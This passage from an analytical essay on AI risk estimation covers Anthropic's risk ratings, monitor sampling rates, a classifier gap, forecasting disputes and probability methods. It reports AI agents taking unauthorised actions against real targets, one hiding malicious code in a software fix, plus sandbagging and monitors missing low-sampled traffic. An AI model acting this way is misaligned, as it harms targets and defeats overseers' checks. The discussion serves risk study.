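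These figures allow a rough check of the argument, assuming the monitor samples at random and recognises every harmful attempt it sees. To have a better than even chance of seeing at least one attempt, it would need three attempts to occur at a sampling rate of 25%, but about 350 at 0.2%. The argument is therefore plausible for coding agents and weak for the other traffic, unless some other safeguard catches the attempts. According to rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to change its rating were in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

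A single published sampling rate is enough to test one step, so a reader can find this weakness without a full probabilistic analysis, but could not have found it from the word "low".

### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic changed the misalignment rating mainly because of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute gave models internet access without their usual safeguards and ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, an agent tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine fix to someone else's software.

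Anthropic had not yet seen the records of these runs when it published the report. According to rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" as a precaution. In a later document on Claude Fable 5.1, it attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The new rating could therefore mean that Anthropic thinks its models are more dangerous, or that it is less sure how dangerous they are. Lower confidence alone can justify a higher rating. In the example above, if the company's confidence that its models lack covert capabilities falls from 99% to 95%, the overall risk rises from about 0.2% to 0.8%, even though the company still thinks the safer case is by far the more likely. But a reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether the company has changed its best guess or its confidence. The difference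 matters because more dangerous models need stronger safeguards, whereas more investigation may be enough if the company is only less sure.

### Eleven months without a safeguard

The rating for known chemical and biological weapons changed for another reason. In February, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards included classifiers (AI programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones) and that it manually vetted users it exempted from them.

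But from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations between the models and outside contractors hired to give feedback on them. About 50,000 contractors, vetted only by the firms that supplied them, took part in about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considered this more serious than the change in the misalignment rating.

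After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations it had kept. The search flagged 62 conversations that were not authorised tests, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. It also argued that a person would need help over many weeks, not a few exchanges, to get much closer to a biological weapon. This offers some reassurance, but how much depends on how many dangerous conversations the search missed and how many Anthropic had not kept.

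rud.is calls the effect on the rating a "quiet retroactive downgrade", meaning that Anthropic now takes a less favourable view of the risk than it did before. The dates fit this account. When Anthropic published the February report, the gap had been open for about nine months, so its rating rested partly on a safeguard that was not working for these contractors. The later disclosure is also the kind that its policy requires.

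A stated probability of failure would have helped readers work out how much the gap mattered. Suppose Anthropic had written in February that an attacker had a 1% chance of getting past the classifiers. Once it disclosed the gap, readers could have replaced 1% with 100% for the contractors. If one would-be attacker in 50 was a contractor, the average chance of getting through was about 3%, three times the stated figure. If it was one in 1,000, the average was about 1.1%, and the gap hardly mattered. Readers would then know that the important question was how many would-be attackers had worked as contractors, which they can't learn from a change in rating from "very low" to "low".

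However, the original 1% would have been wrong, and it might have made the February report more convincing than it should have been. Developers usually estimate such a figure by asking skilled testers to get past a classifier that is switched on, and no number of these tests would have revealed that it was off elsewhere. Maintenance had similarly left Three Mile Island's backup pumps unavailable.

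An analyst who drew a fault tree might have done better. The tree would need a separate entry for "classifier not running", and somebody would have to check each group of users to estimate its probability. That check could have uncovered the gap even if the estimate was poor. The tree should also show that one setting controlled both the classifiers and their records, so the analyst could not treat their failures as independent.

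### METR's review of the February report

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the February section on automated research. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic had not given enough evidence for this.

Much of Anthropic's case rested on a survey of 16 employees about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", which matters in a sample this small because each person is about 6% of it.

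METR also objected that Anthropic had argued only that its model was far from being able to automate research fully. AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced the researchers, and this might be dangerous too. The objection had become more pressing by August, when, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though it didn't believe the speed had doubled.

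METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field of research. The tests are stronger evidence than the lack of reports, since a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

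METR could identify a miscounted answer and a missing scenario because Anthropic had published its reasoning. But the rating of very low risk was so vague that METR could still agree with it after much of the argument for it had failed. If Anthropic had claimed that the risk was below 1 in 100,000, METR would have had to judge whether the new evidence supported that figure, which is much harder.

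### The case for an argued conclusion

Nobody has a credible figure for the chance that an AI model secretly sabotages safety research. A developer that had to publish one might choose 0.01% because it sounds small enough, and others might then repeat it without the caveats. If the developer gives an argument instead, it can set out what it knows, and readers can challenge each step. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic set out how much reassurance each kind of evidence gave for each pathway, which is useful even without an overall figure.

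However, these benefits come from publishing the reasoning, so a developer could add a rough probability to the same argument and keep them. Some of the reasoning is also secret. The August report publicly describes the monitoring system, but Anthropic removed the specific ways to disable it. This is a sensible precaution, though it means that outsiders can't check an important part of the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the report moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst of what it knew.

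Leveson's more basic objection is that arguments for safety invite confirmation bias. A team that has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may explain away signs of danger. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

This is a serious problem for AI developers, because they write the arguments themselves and want to release their models. It is worse when the evidence is that nothing bad has happened. A team that already believes its model is harmless will be reassured by a monitoring log that shows no incidents, even if the monitor sees only 0.2% of the traffic. Using probabilities doesn't remove the bias. NASA's managers, for example, put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, which was far too low.

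Anthropic has taken some steps to address Leveson's objection. Its policy commits it to investigating "the case for risk", and both an internal team and METR reviewed the pilot report. But the policy requires a full outside review only in limited circumstances, such as when a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has redacted so much that the public can't judge the conclusion. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally give the final approval. A reviewer assigned to argue that the model is unsafe, with access to the same evidence, would answer the objection more directly.

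### Safety cases and risk models

Anthropic's reports resemble safety cases. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, described the pilot report as a safety case. The report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and traced nine pathways to catastrophic harm. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong post, more cautiously called it "something like a safety case".

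An analyst building a risk model starts with things that could go wrong, and the resulting estimate may be unacceptably high. Someone writing a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe enough, divides it into smaller claims, and looks for evidence for each. In the phishing example, a risk model gives an estimate of 0.02 blackouts a year. A safety case might include the claim that the AI model doesn't significantly increase the risk of a blackout, because it refuses to write phishing emails and because nobody can reach the control room from the office network.

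A developer could combine an argument with a risk model by claiming that the risk is below a fixed limit and using the model as evidence. The developer would still need to argue that the model includes the right scenarios and that its inputs are sound, because a simulation can't establish either.

Suppose Anthropic attached a probability of 90% to each of the eight main claims in its August argument. If the claims were independent, the chance that all eight were true would be about 43%. But several of them depend on the claim about covert capabilities, so they are likely to be true or false together. Without knowing how the claims depend on one another, an analyst could conclude only that the chance is between 20% and 90%.

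Even a reliable figure would be easy to misread. A 43% chance that all the claims are true leaves a 57% chance that at least one is false, which isn't the same as a 57% chance of catastrophe. A false claim makes the argument unsound, but the model may still be harmless, or another safeguard may be enough. Anthropic, for example, relies mainly on the claim that unknown misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist, and is less confident that it could contain such misalignment. To estimate the probability of harm, an analyst would have to estimate what happens when each claim or combination of claims is false, which makes 255 cases for eight claims.

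Some claims also lack a clear test. An engineer can count how often a valve sticks, but no similar record exists for "we have thought of all the important pathways". Experts can still say how strongly they believe it, and they may have good reasons. Anthropic became less confident in another claim, that models would not become severely misaligned unless someone trained them to be, after AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, but without a published probability, readers can't tell how much its confidence fell.

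## The case for ranges and bounds instead of single probabilities

A developer that finds "low" too vague and "1 in 1,000" too precise could publish a range. The evidence about catastrophes that have never happened has large gaps, and a single probability doesn't show how much of it comes from evidence and how much from filling those gaps.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die to explain the problem. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Someone has seen only three of the die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. If the three unseen sides are also blank, the chance of rolling a star is 1/6. If all three have stars, it is 4/6.

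A person who has to give one number might say 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have stars. Another might treat each unseen side as equally likely to be starred or blank, and get 5/12, or about 42%. The die provides no evidence for preferring either method. On the strictest version of this view, an analyst should report only the range from 1/6 to 4/6, because the evidence doesn't justify choosing any point inside it. Lohn, however, accepts 1/3 as a reasonable estimate. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is both for and against the outcome.

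On Kaplan and Garrick's scale of belief, a person could give a probability of 1/3 to rolling a star with this die and with another die whose two stars and four blanks are all in view, and would accept the same bets on either. Seeing one more side of this die would change its estimate to 1/2 or 1/4, while the estimate for the other die would stay the same because all its sides are already visible.

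### Belief and plausibility

Lohn uses two terms from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a proposition, so the belief in a star is 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Two sides are certainly blank, so the plausibility of a star is 1 − 2/6, or 4/6. The difference between plausibility and belief, 3/6, is ignorance. Once someone has seen all six sides, both numbers equal the ordinary probability.

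Beliefs in an outcome and its opposite also need not add up to 1, as probabilities must. If the probability of a star were 1/6, the probability of a blank would be 5/6, but here the belief in a star is 1/6 and the belief in a blank is only 2/6.

In the phishing example, the one-in-five chance that the AI model helps an attacker suits this treatment. Suppose that 20 testers each send the model up to 100 prompts to get round its refusals, and the developer checks their progress only after 10 prompts and after 100. Two testers have succeeded by the first check and six in total by the second, when the other 14 give up. The developer wants to know how likely an attacker willing to send 50 prompts is to succeed.

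At least two and at most six of the 20 testers had succeeded by the 50th prompt. If attackers resemble the testers, the belief that an attacker succeeds is 10% and the plausibility is 30%. With the other inputs unchanged, the estimate is 0.01 to 0.03 blackouts a year, or one every 33 to 100 years.

### Probability boxes

The developer can do the same for any number of prompts. The lower and upper figures then form two curves. The area between them, called a probability box, contains every distribution that fits the evidence.

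| Prompts an attacker will send | Lowest share who succeed | Highest share who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 10% | 30% |
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 100% |

To draw a single curve instead, the analyst would have to assume when the four later successes happened and how many of the 14 who gave up would have succeeded eventually. Lohn objects that probability distributions impose this kind of structure, which analysts can rarely justify. The box shows readers where evidence is missing and how to get more. Checking the testers after 50 prompts would settle the second row, but only longer tests would narrow the last one.

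An analyst who draws a probability box claims only that the true risk curve lies somewhere inside it, whereas one who draws the family of risk curves at Paté-Cornell's highest level also gives some curves more weight than others.

Even that claim can be too strong. This box covers the gaps in the developer's records, but 20 testers are a small sample, and they may be less patient or skilled than real attackers. The analyst could widen the box to allow for this, but would have to judge how far.

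### What an expert means by 25%

Lohn applies the same terms to forecasts of AI catastrophe. He cites a study in which a group concerned about AI put the chance that it causes human extinction by 2100 at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. To interpret such answers, he divides an expert's view into evidence for catastrophe ($C$), evidence against it ($N$) and ignorance ($I$), which add up to one. The probability then depends only on the first two:

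$$p = \frac{C}{C + N}$$

An expert with $C$ = 0.25, $N$ = 0.75 and no ignorance ($I$ = 0) gives a probability of 25%, and so does an expert with $C$ = 0.001, $N$ = 0.003 and $I$ = 0.996. The first expert claims to know everything relevant, so the plausibility of extinction is also 25%. The second has almost no evidence either way, so the plausibility is 99.7%. A policymaker who hears only "25%" from each can't tell which expert has almost no evidence.

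The two groups could even have the same belief in extinction and disagree only about how strong the evidence against it is. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the experts the extra questions. Their reasons suggest that their beliefs did differ, however. The concerned group was impressed that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

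The method works poorly when an expert knows very little. If the second expert's evidence against extinction fell from 0.003 to 0.001, the probability would jump from 25% to 50%, although the expert would still know almost nothing.

Combining experts' judgments is even harder. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% confident in a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief is 32%, because each expert adds an independent reason for concern. If the remainders represent evidence against a catastrophe, the combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn calls this variety of rules and results an important shortcoming. He also concedes that experts have had less practice judging belief and plausibility than judging probability, and that both are still attempts to quantify the unknowable.

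### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on probabilities of AI extinction at all. They say that officials who restrict people's freedom owe them an explanation, and that nobody can explain where these numbers come from. A forecaster could try to convince a sceptic with past frequencies, a model, or their own judgement.

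Forecasters have looked for past frequencies that might apply to AI in animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is informative about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good model can make up for a lack of precedents. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. These methods work because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and no comparable theory exists for either.

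The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction) spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, but a quarter of the experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, and their written reasons were mostly speculation.

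Narayanan and Kapoor object to trusting forecasters on AI because of their record on other questions. They doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to AI, and they argue that a record reveals little about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answered different sets of questions, each would need to answer about a hundred million before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of getting the better score under a common scoring rule. But if both answered the same questions, all about events rarer than 1%, a rough calculation suggests that about a thousand would be enough. The doubt about whether skill carries over is harder to answer, because nobody can test forecasters on extinction.

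Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it. They justify looking less hard for reasons the estimates might be too low by arguing that advocates use high estimates to call for restrictions and so carry the burden of proof. That argument concerns who has to produce evidence and doesn't establish how large the risk is.

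They don't object in principle to giving a probability for a unique event, and they think governments should do something about the risk. In a new introduction to the essay (2026), they add that they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone and that quantitative forecasts are generally good. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Their objection also has less force for common crimes. Lohn points out that cyber intrusions happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics. But experts still have to estimate the effect of AI in models such as Murray and colleagues'.

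The forecasters' main defence is their record. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard called AIRO, on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophes. The institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026, and sees this as some reason to trust such forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt applies here too, because a benchmark can only use questions with known answers.

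A better defence is that forecasts can be useful for comparisons even when the probabilities themselves are unreliable. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on its panel gives a 1% chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Both figures could be badly wrong, but they show how much the experts think the pace matters. A government that ignores such forecasts must still decide how much to spend on the danger, and any budget implies some view of how likely it is.

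### How far apart the estimates are

Public estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from a fraction of 1% to well over half, but they often describe different events. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, such as the collapse of democracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Individual researchers usually talk about extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several of their figures, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports a recent one from Geoffrey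 Hinton.

| Source and date of estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people | By 2030; by 2050 | 0.3%; 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO, 10 September 2026 | AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of people | By 2030; by 2050 | 0.47%; 6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |
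| Saeri and colleagues, September–November 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage | By late 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | Human extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |

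The institute's panel shows most clearly how much an estimate depends on the definition of catastrophe. In the same survey, the median expert gave 2% for the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2050 and 62% for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, 31 times as much. When the panel and AIRO estimated nearly the same outcome for 2050, their answers differed by only a factor of three.

Definitions also account for some of the gap between the panel's 0.3% by 2030 and the figures above 10% from Saeri and colleagues. They make this point about earlier forecasting tournaments, which defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The respondents also differed, since Saeri and colleagues surveyed specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated only risks in their own field. Readers also can't add the 18 risks together. If each had a 10% chance and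 they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but if a single disaster would set off all 18, the chance would be 10%. The survey didn't ask how the risks were related.

Different definitions can't explain Hubinger's estimate, however. He gives extinction within a decade at least five times the probability that the panel gives to a less severe outcome over a longer period, so matching the definitions would widen the gap. People also disagree when they answer the same question. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 participants worked together on their differences. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

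People tend to drop definitions and dates when they repeat a figure. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, but Axios reports that he spoke only of things going very badly. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly applies Hubinger's estimate to the next decade, but its summary gives the period as "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

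### Choosing an action from a range

In Lohn's example, the range for the expert who knows almost nothing is 0.1% to 99.7%. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that claims about extinction must be possible to disprove. A range this wide is almost impossible to disprove, and it gives a policymaker no guidance without a further rule for making decisions.

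Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack would cause $10 billion of harm and a developer can only put the probability of an attack this year between 0.1% and 10%. A new safeguard would cost $50 million and halve that probability. The table shows the expected harm plus the cost of the safeguard.

| | If the probability is 0.1% | If the probability is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | $10 million | $1,000 million |
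| With the safeguard | $55 million | $550 million |

One rule is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The developer's worst result is $1,000 million without the safeguard and $550 million with it, so it installs the safeguard. This protects the developer against the more serious mistake without requiring it to pick a probability inside the range.

But the decision then depends entirely on the top of the range. If the top is 10%, the rule would justify paying up to $500 million for the safeguard. If the developer knew less and could rule out only probabilities above 99.7%, the rule would justify paying almost $5 billion. Anyone could therefore increase the spending by raising a possibility that nobody can rule out. The rule also gives less guidance when every option has a terrible worst case. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, believe that restricting AI development would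 probably increase the risk of extinction.

A less extreme rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the best and worst results. If $w$ is the weight on the worst, the developer installs the safeguard when

$$55 + 495w < 10 + 990w$$

which is true when $w$ is more than 1/11, or about 9%. A fairly optimistic developer would still install it.

The evidence doesn't determine the weight, though. In this example, a weight of 1/11 leads to the same choice as assuming that the probability is 1%, so the developer has still picked a point in the range. The rule at least makes clear that the choice reflects the developer's caution. Putting a 10% weight on the worst case in the range from 0.1% to 99.7% amounts to acting on a probability of about 10%. Some of the 10% figures in the public debate may have a similar origin. Axios notes that inside an AI company such a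 number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and Hinton said of his own estimate that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

Sometimes a range or bound is enough to make a decision. A developer that has to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 doesn't need a best estimate if it can show that the risk is at most 1 in 50,000. And if the safeguard cost $4 million, it would be worth installing at either end of the range, because even at 0.1% it would prevent $5 million of expected harm. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like this, which suit many estimates of the risk and help even if it is negligible. A reader replied under their essay that policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. The $4 million safeguard might not be good enough, because if the probability of an attack is 10%, installing it still leaves $500 million of expected harm, and the developer may need to delay the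 release as well.

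## The same hazard calculated both ways

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how many people one kind of AI-assisted attack will kill in an average year. It multiplies four inputs: the number of attempts a year, the chance that its safeguards fail, the chance that the attempt then succeeds, and the number of deaths per success. The developer doesn't know the true value of any input, so it gives each one a probability distribution. All the numbers in this example are invented.

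Each distribution is lognormal, so the logarithm of the input follows the normal bell curve. This shape suits an estimate that could be wrong by some factor in either direction. Burmaster and Hull, in *Using Lognormal Distributions in Risk Assessments*, describe it as central to health and ecological work. The 95th percentile of every input is ten times its median, so the developer assigns a 5% chance that the true value is more than ten times the median and a 5% chance that it is less than a tenth of it.

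| Input | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1 | 2.66 | 10 |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 0.01 | 0.0266 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the attempt then succeeds | 0.01 | 0.0266 | 0.1 |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 2,660 | 10,000 |
| All four multiplied, in deaths a year | 0.1 | 5 | 1,000 |

A developer could defend any of the three products in the bottom row as a point estimate, although the largest is 10,000 times the smallest.

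### Mean against median

Multiplying the medians gives 0.1 deaths a year. This is also the median of the result, so the developer thinks the true risk is as likely to be above that figure as below it.

To find the mean, the developer needs the width of each bell curve, $\sigma$. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, and here that distance is the logarithm of 10:

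$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 10}{1.645} \approx 1.40$$

The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which is about 2.66. If the inputs are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means:

$$0.1 \times 2.66^4 \approx 5$$

The mean is 50 times the median because an input can be far above its median but can't fall below zero. The mean is higher than about 92% of the values the developer considers possible, and the worst 5% of those values account for almost nine-tenths of it. Someone who reads only the best estimate of 0.1 can't know about that worst 5%.

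The developer also has to say whether its inputs are medians, means or the experts' most likely values. If 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 1,000 were means instead of medians, the mean result would be 0.1 and the median only 0.002. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* warns that combining most likely values directly is "statistically unsound". In this example, the most likely value of each input is about a seventh of its median, and multiplying the four most likely values gives 0.00004 deaths a year.

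A mean of 5 can also mislead readers by suggesting a small, steady toll, even though nobody would die in more than 99.8% of years. Multiplying the means of the first three inputs gives about 0.0019 successful attacks a year, or roughly one every 530 years, with an average of 2,660 deaths in each.

The calculation also has a small error. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so each of the two probabilities has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being above 1, which is impossible for a probability. If the developer replaces those values with 1, the mean falls from 5.04 to 4.93.

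A developer that used Monte Carlo simulation would have trouble estimating this mean precisely, because so much of it comes from rare draws. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is about 2 deaths a year. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about four million draws.

### Compounded conservatism

A cautious developer might use the 95th percentile of every input and get 1,000 deaths a year. If the inputs are independent, this figure is far above the 95th percentile of annual deaths, because an unusually high value for one input will often coincide with an ordinary or low value for another. The developer might still assume that the figure is the 95th percentile.

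The logarithms of the inputs add up to the logarithm of the result, and the widths of independent bell curves combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Four curves of width $\sigma$ give one of width $2\sigma$. The 95th percentile of the result is therefore $10^2$ times its median, not $10^4$ times:

$$0.1 \times 10^2 = 10$$

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, describes how combining the same high percentile of several independent inputs gives a higher percentile of the result. In this example, four 95th percentiles give the 99.95th, so the developer thinks there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the true risk is above 1,000 deaths a year. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, uses this percentile as one measure of the effect. Her other measure is the cautious figure divided by the true value at the intended percentile,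 which here is 1,000 / 10 = 100.

The effect grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten independent inputs of equal width, the chance that the true risk exceeds the product of their 95th percentiles is about 1 in 10 million. A developer that breaks an attack into more steps, perhaps for a more thorough analysis, can therefore unintentionally make its cautious figure much more extreme.

Cullen found that the effect was dramatic in some cases and smaller in others. One reason is that a single input may account for most of the uncertainty. Suppose the 95th percentile is 1,000 times the median for one input and twice the median for each of the other three. Multiplying the four 95th percentiles gives 8,000 times the median result, while the true 95th percentile is about 1,100 times the median. The cautious figure is too high by a factor of about 7 instead of 100.

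The dispute affects the clean-up of polluted land. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, EPA intended that no more than 5–10% of the people who might be exposed should face a risk above its target, but its own instructions combined so many cautious values that they required far more protection than that. The developer can reduce the problem, as EPA tries to, by using high values for only some inputs. If it uses 95th percentiles for two inputs and medians for the other two, it gets 10 deaths a year, which is exactly the 95th percentile of the result. The match is exact only because the four inputs are independent and equally uncertain.

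The figure of 1,000 is valid as an upper estimate, but readers can't tell from it whether the developer thinks the chance of a higher risk is 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000. They might demand very different safeguards in the two cases. Readers of a hazard quotient have the same difficulty.

### Inputs that rise and fall together

All these results change if the inputs aren't independent. Suppose they rise and fall together, so that when one is at its 95th percentile, the others are too. At that point there would be ten attempts a year, each probability would be 0.1, and each success would kill 10,000 people. The 95th percentile of the result would be 1,000 deaths a year, the same as the cautious product. The cautious product is therefore a large overstatement only if the inputs are largely independent.

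The table also shows two intermediate cases. The median is 0.1 deaths a year in every row, and the developer has capped the probabilities at 1.

| How the inputs vary | 95th percentile | Mean | Chance that the risk is above 1,000 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 4.9 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Only the two probabilities move in step | 28 | 28 | 1 in 280 |
| Every pair of logarithms has a correlation of 0.5 | 145 | 860 | 1 in 53 |
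| All four move in step | 1,000 | 22,000 | 1 in 20 |

The mean in the bottom row is not believable, because about 70% of it comes from a 1 in 2,000 chance that more than 100 attacks a year all succeed and each kill more than 100,000 people. The cap hardly mattered for independent inputs, but without it this mean would be about 640,000. The bottom row is useful as a limit, but even a correlation of 0.5 raises the mean more than a hundredfold.

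Conditional probabilities don't solve this problem. The developer has estimated the chance of success specifically for attackers who get past its safeguards, so it has already allowed for the possibility that they are more skilled. But it could be wrong about both probabilities for the same reason. For example, if it has underestimated how much its model helps skilled attackers, both are probably too low.

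### Why AI inputs may be correlated

Jackson and colleagues expect an AI model's abilities to be highly correlated across the steps of an attack. A model that is good at writing malicious software, for instance, is probably also good at helping an attacker avoid detection.

Benchmark scores generally support this, though the strength of the relationship varies. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 79% of the variation in scores among leading models. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, the comparable factor accounted for only about half of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the share at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. In a slightly different set of six benchmarks, it found that all pairs of scores were positively correlated, but the correlation between a coding test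 and a test of difficult general knowledge was only 0.04. That low correlation could easily be a fluke, because the analysis included pairs of tests with as few as five models in common.

Epoch AI also reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.79 between those in different categories. It warns that these figures come from relatively few observations and depend on which models are in the sample. Newer models trained with more computing power tend to do better at everything, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show strong correlations even between unrelated skills.

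These correlations describe differences between AI models, but a developer assessing one model already knows its scores. The nine cybercrime risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* use such scores to account for some of the dependence between steps. It is still uncertain how well the scores represent the AI model's real abilities, and this uncertainty affects many steps at once. Testers may not have found the best way to use the model, or the model may have deliberately performed badly (sandbagging). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that explicitly including the chance of such an error could influence the results more than any other input.

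Suppose there is a 10% chance that the testers missed much of the model's ability, in which case both probabilities in the example are ten times the developer's estimates. The expected product is then 10.9 times the developer's figure, because there is a 90% chance that the figure is right and a 10% chance that it is 100 times too low. An analyst who gave each probability an independent 10% chance of being ten times too low would get an expected product only 3.6 times the developer's figure.

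The number of attempts may also depend on the chance of success, since more people will try an attack that usually works. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its models leave this out. But more attempts could also lead companies to strengthen their defences, in which case a high number of attempts would tend to go with a low chance of success. If those two inputs cancelled each other out completely and the others stayed independent, the 95th percentile would fall from 10 deaths a year to 2.6.

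A developer that wants to include every such relationship soon has too many to estimate. With $n$ inputs, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which is 6 for the four inputs here, 10 for five and 45 for ten. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models simply assume independence and that this is rarely justified. They add that modelling the relationships can introduce new quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose, which is a good reason to keep the number of inputs small.

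One shortcut is to add a shared cause, such as attackers' skill, and estimate how strongly each input depends on it. Ten inputs then need ten estimates instead of 45, provided a single cause explains most of the relationships. Another is to use a copula, a function that controls how inputs vary together without changing the distribution of any one of them. Touzet and colleagues note that choosing the right one can be difficult. Two copulas with the same overall correlation can differ in how often every input is extreme at once, which is the case that matters most for a catastrophe.

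If the evidence can't establish the correlations, the developer can at least publish results for several assumptions about them, as in the table above. A reader who saw only the distribution from the top row would learn that the 95th percentile is 10 deaths a year, but not that it could be 145 under an assumption at least as plausible. The distribution would look more complete than a point estimate, although much of its width depends on a choice the reader can't see.

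### When the mean stops being informative

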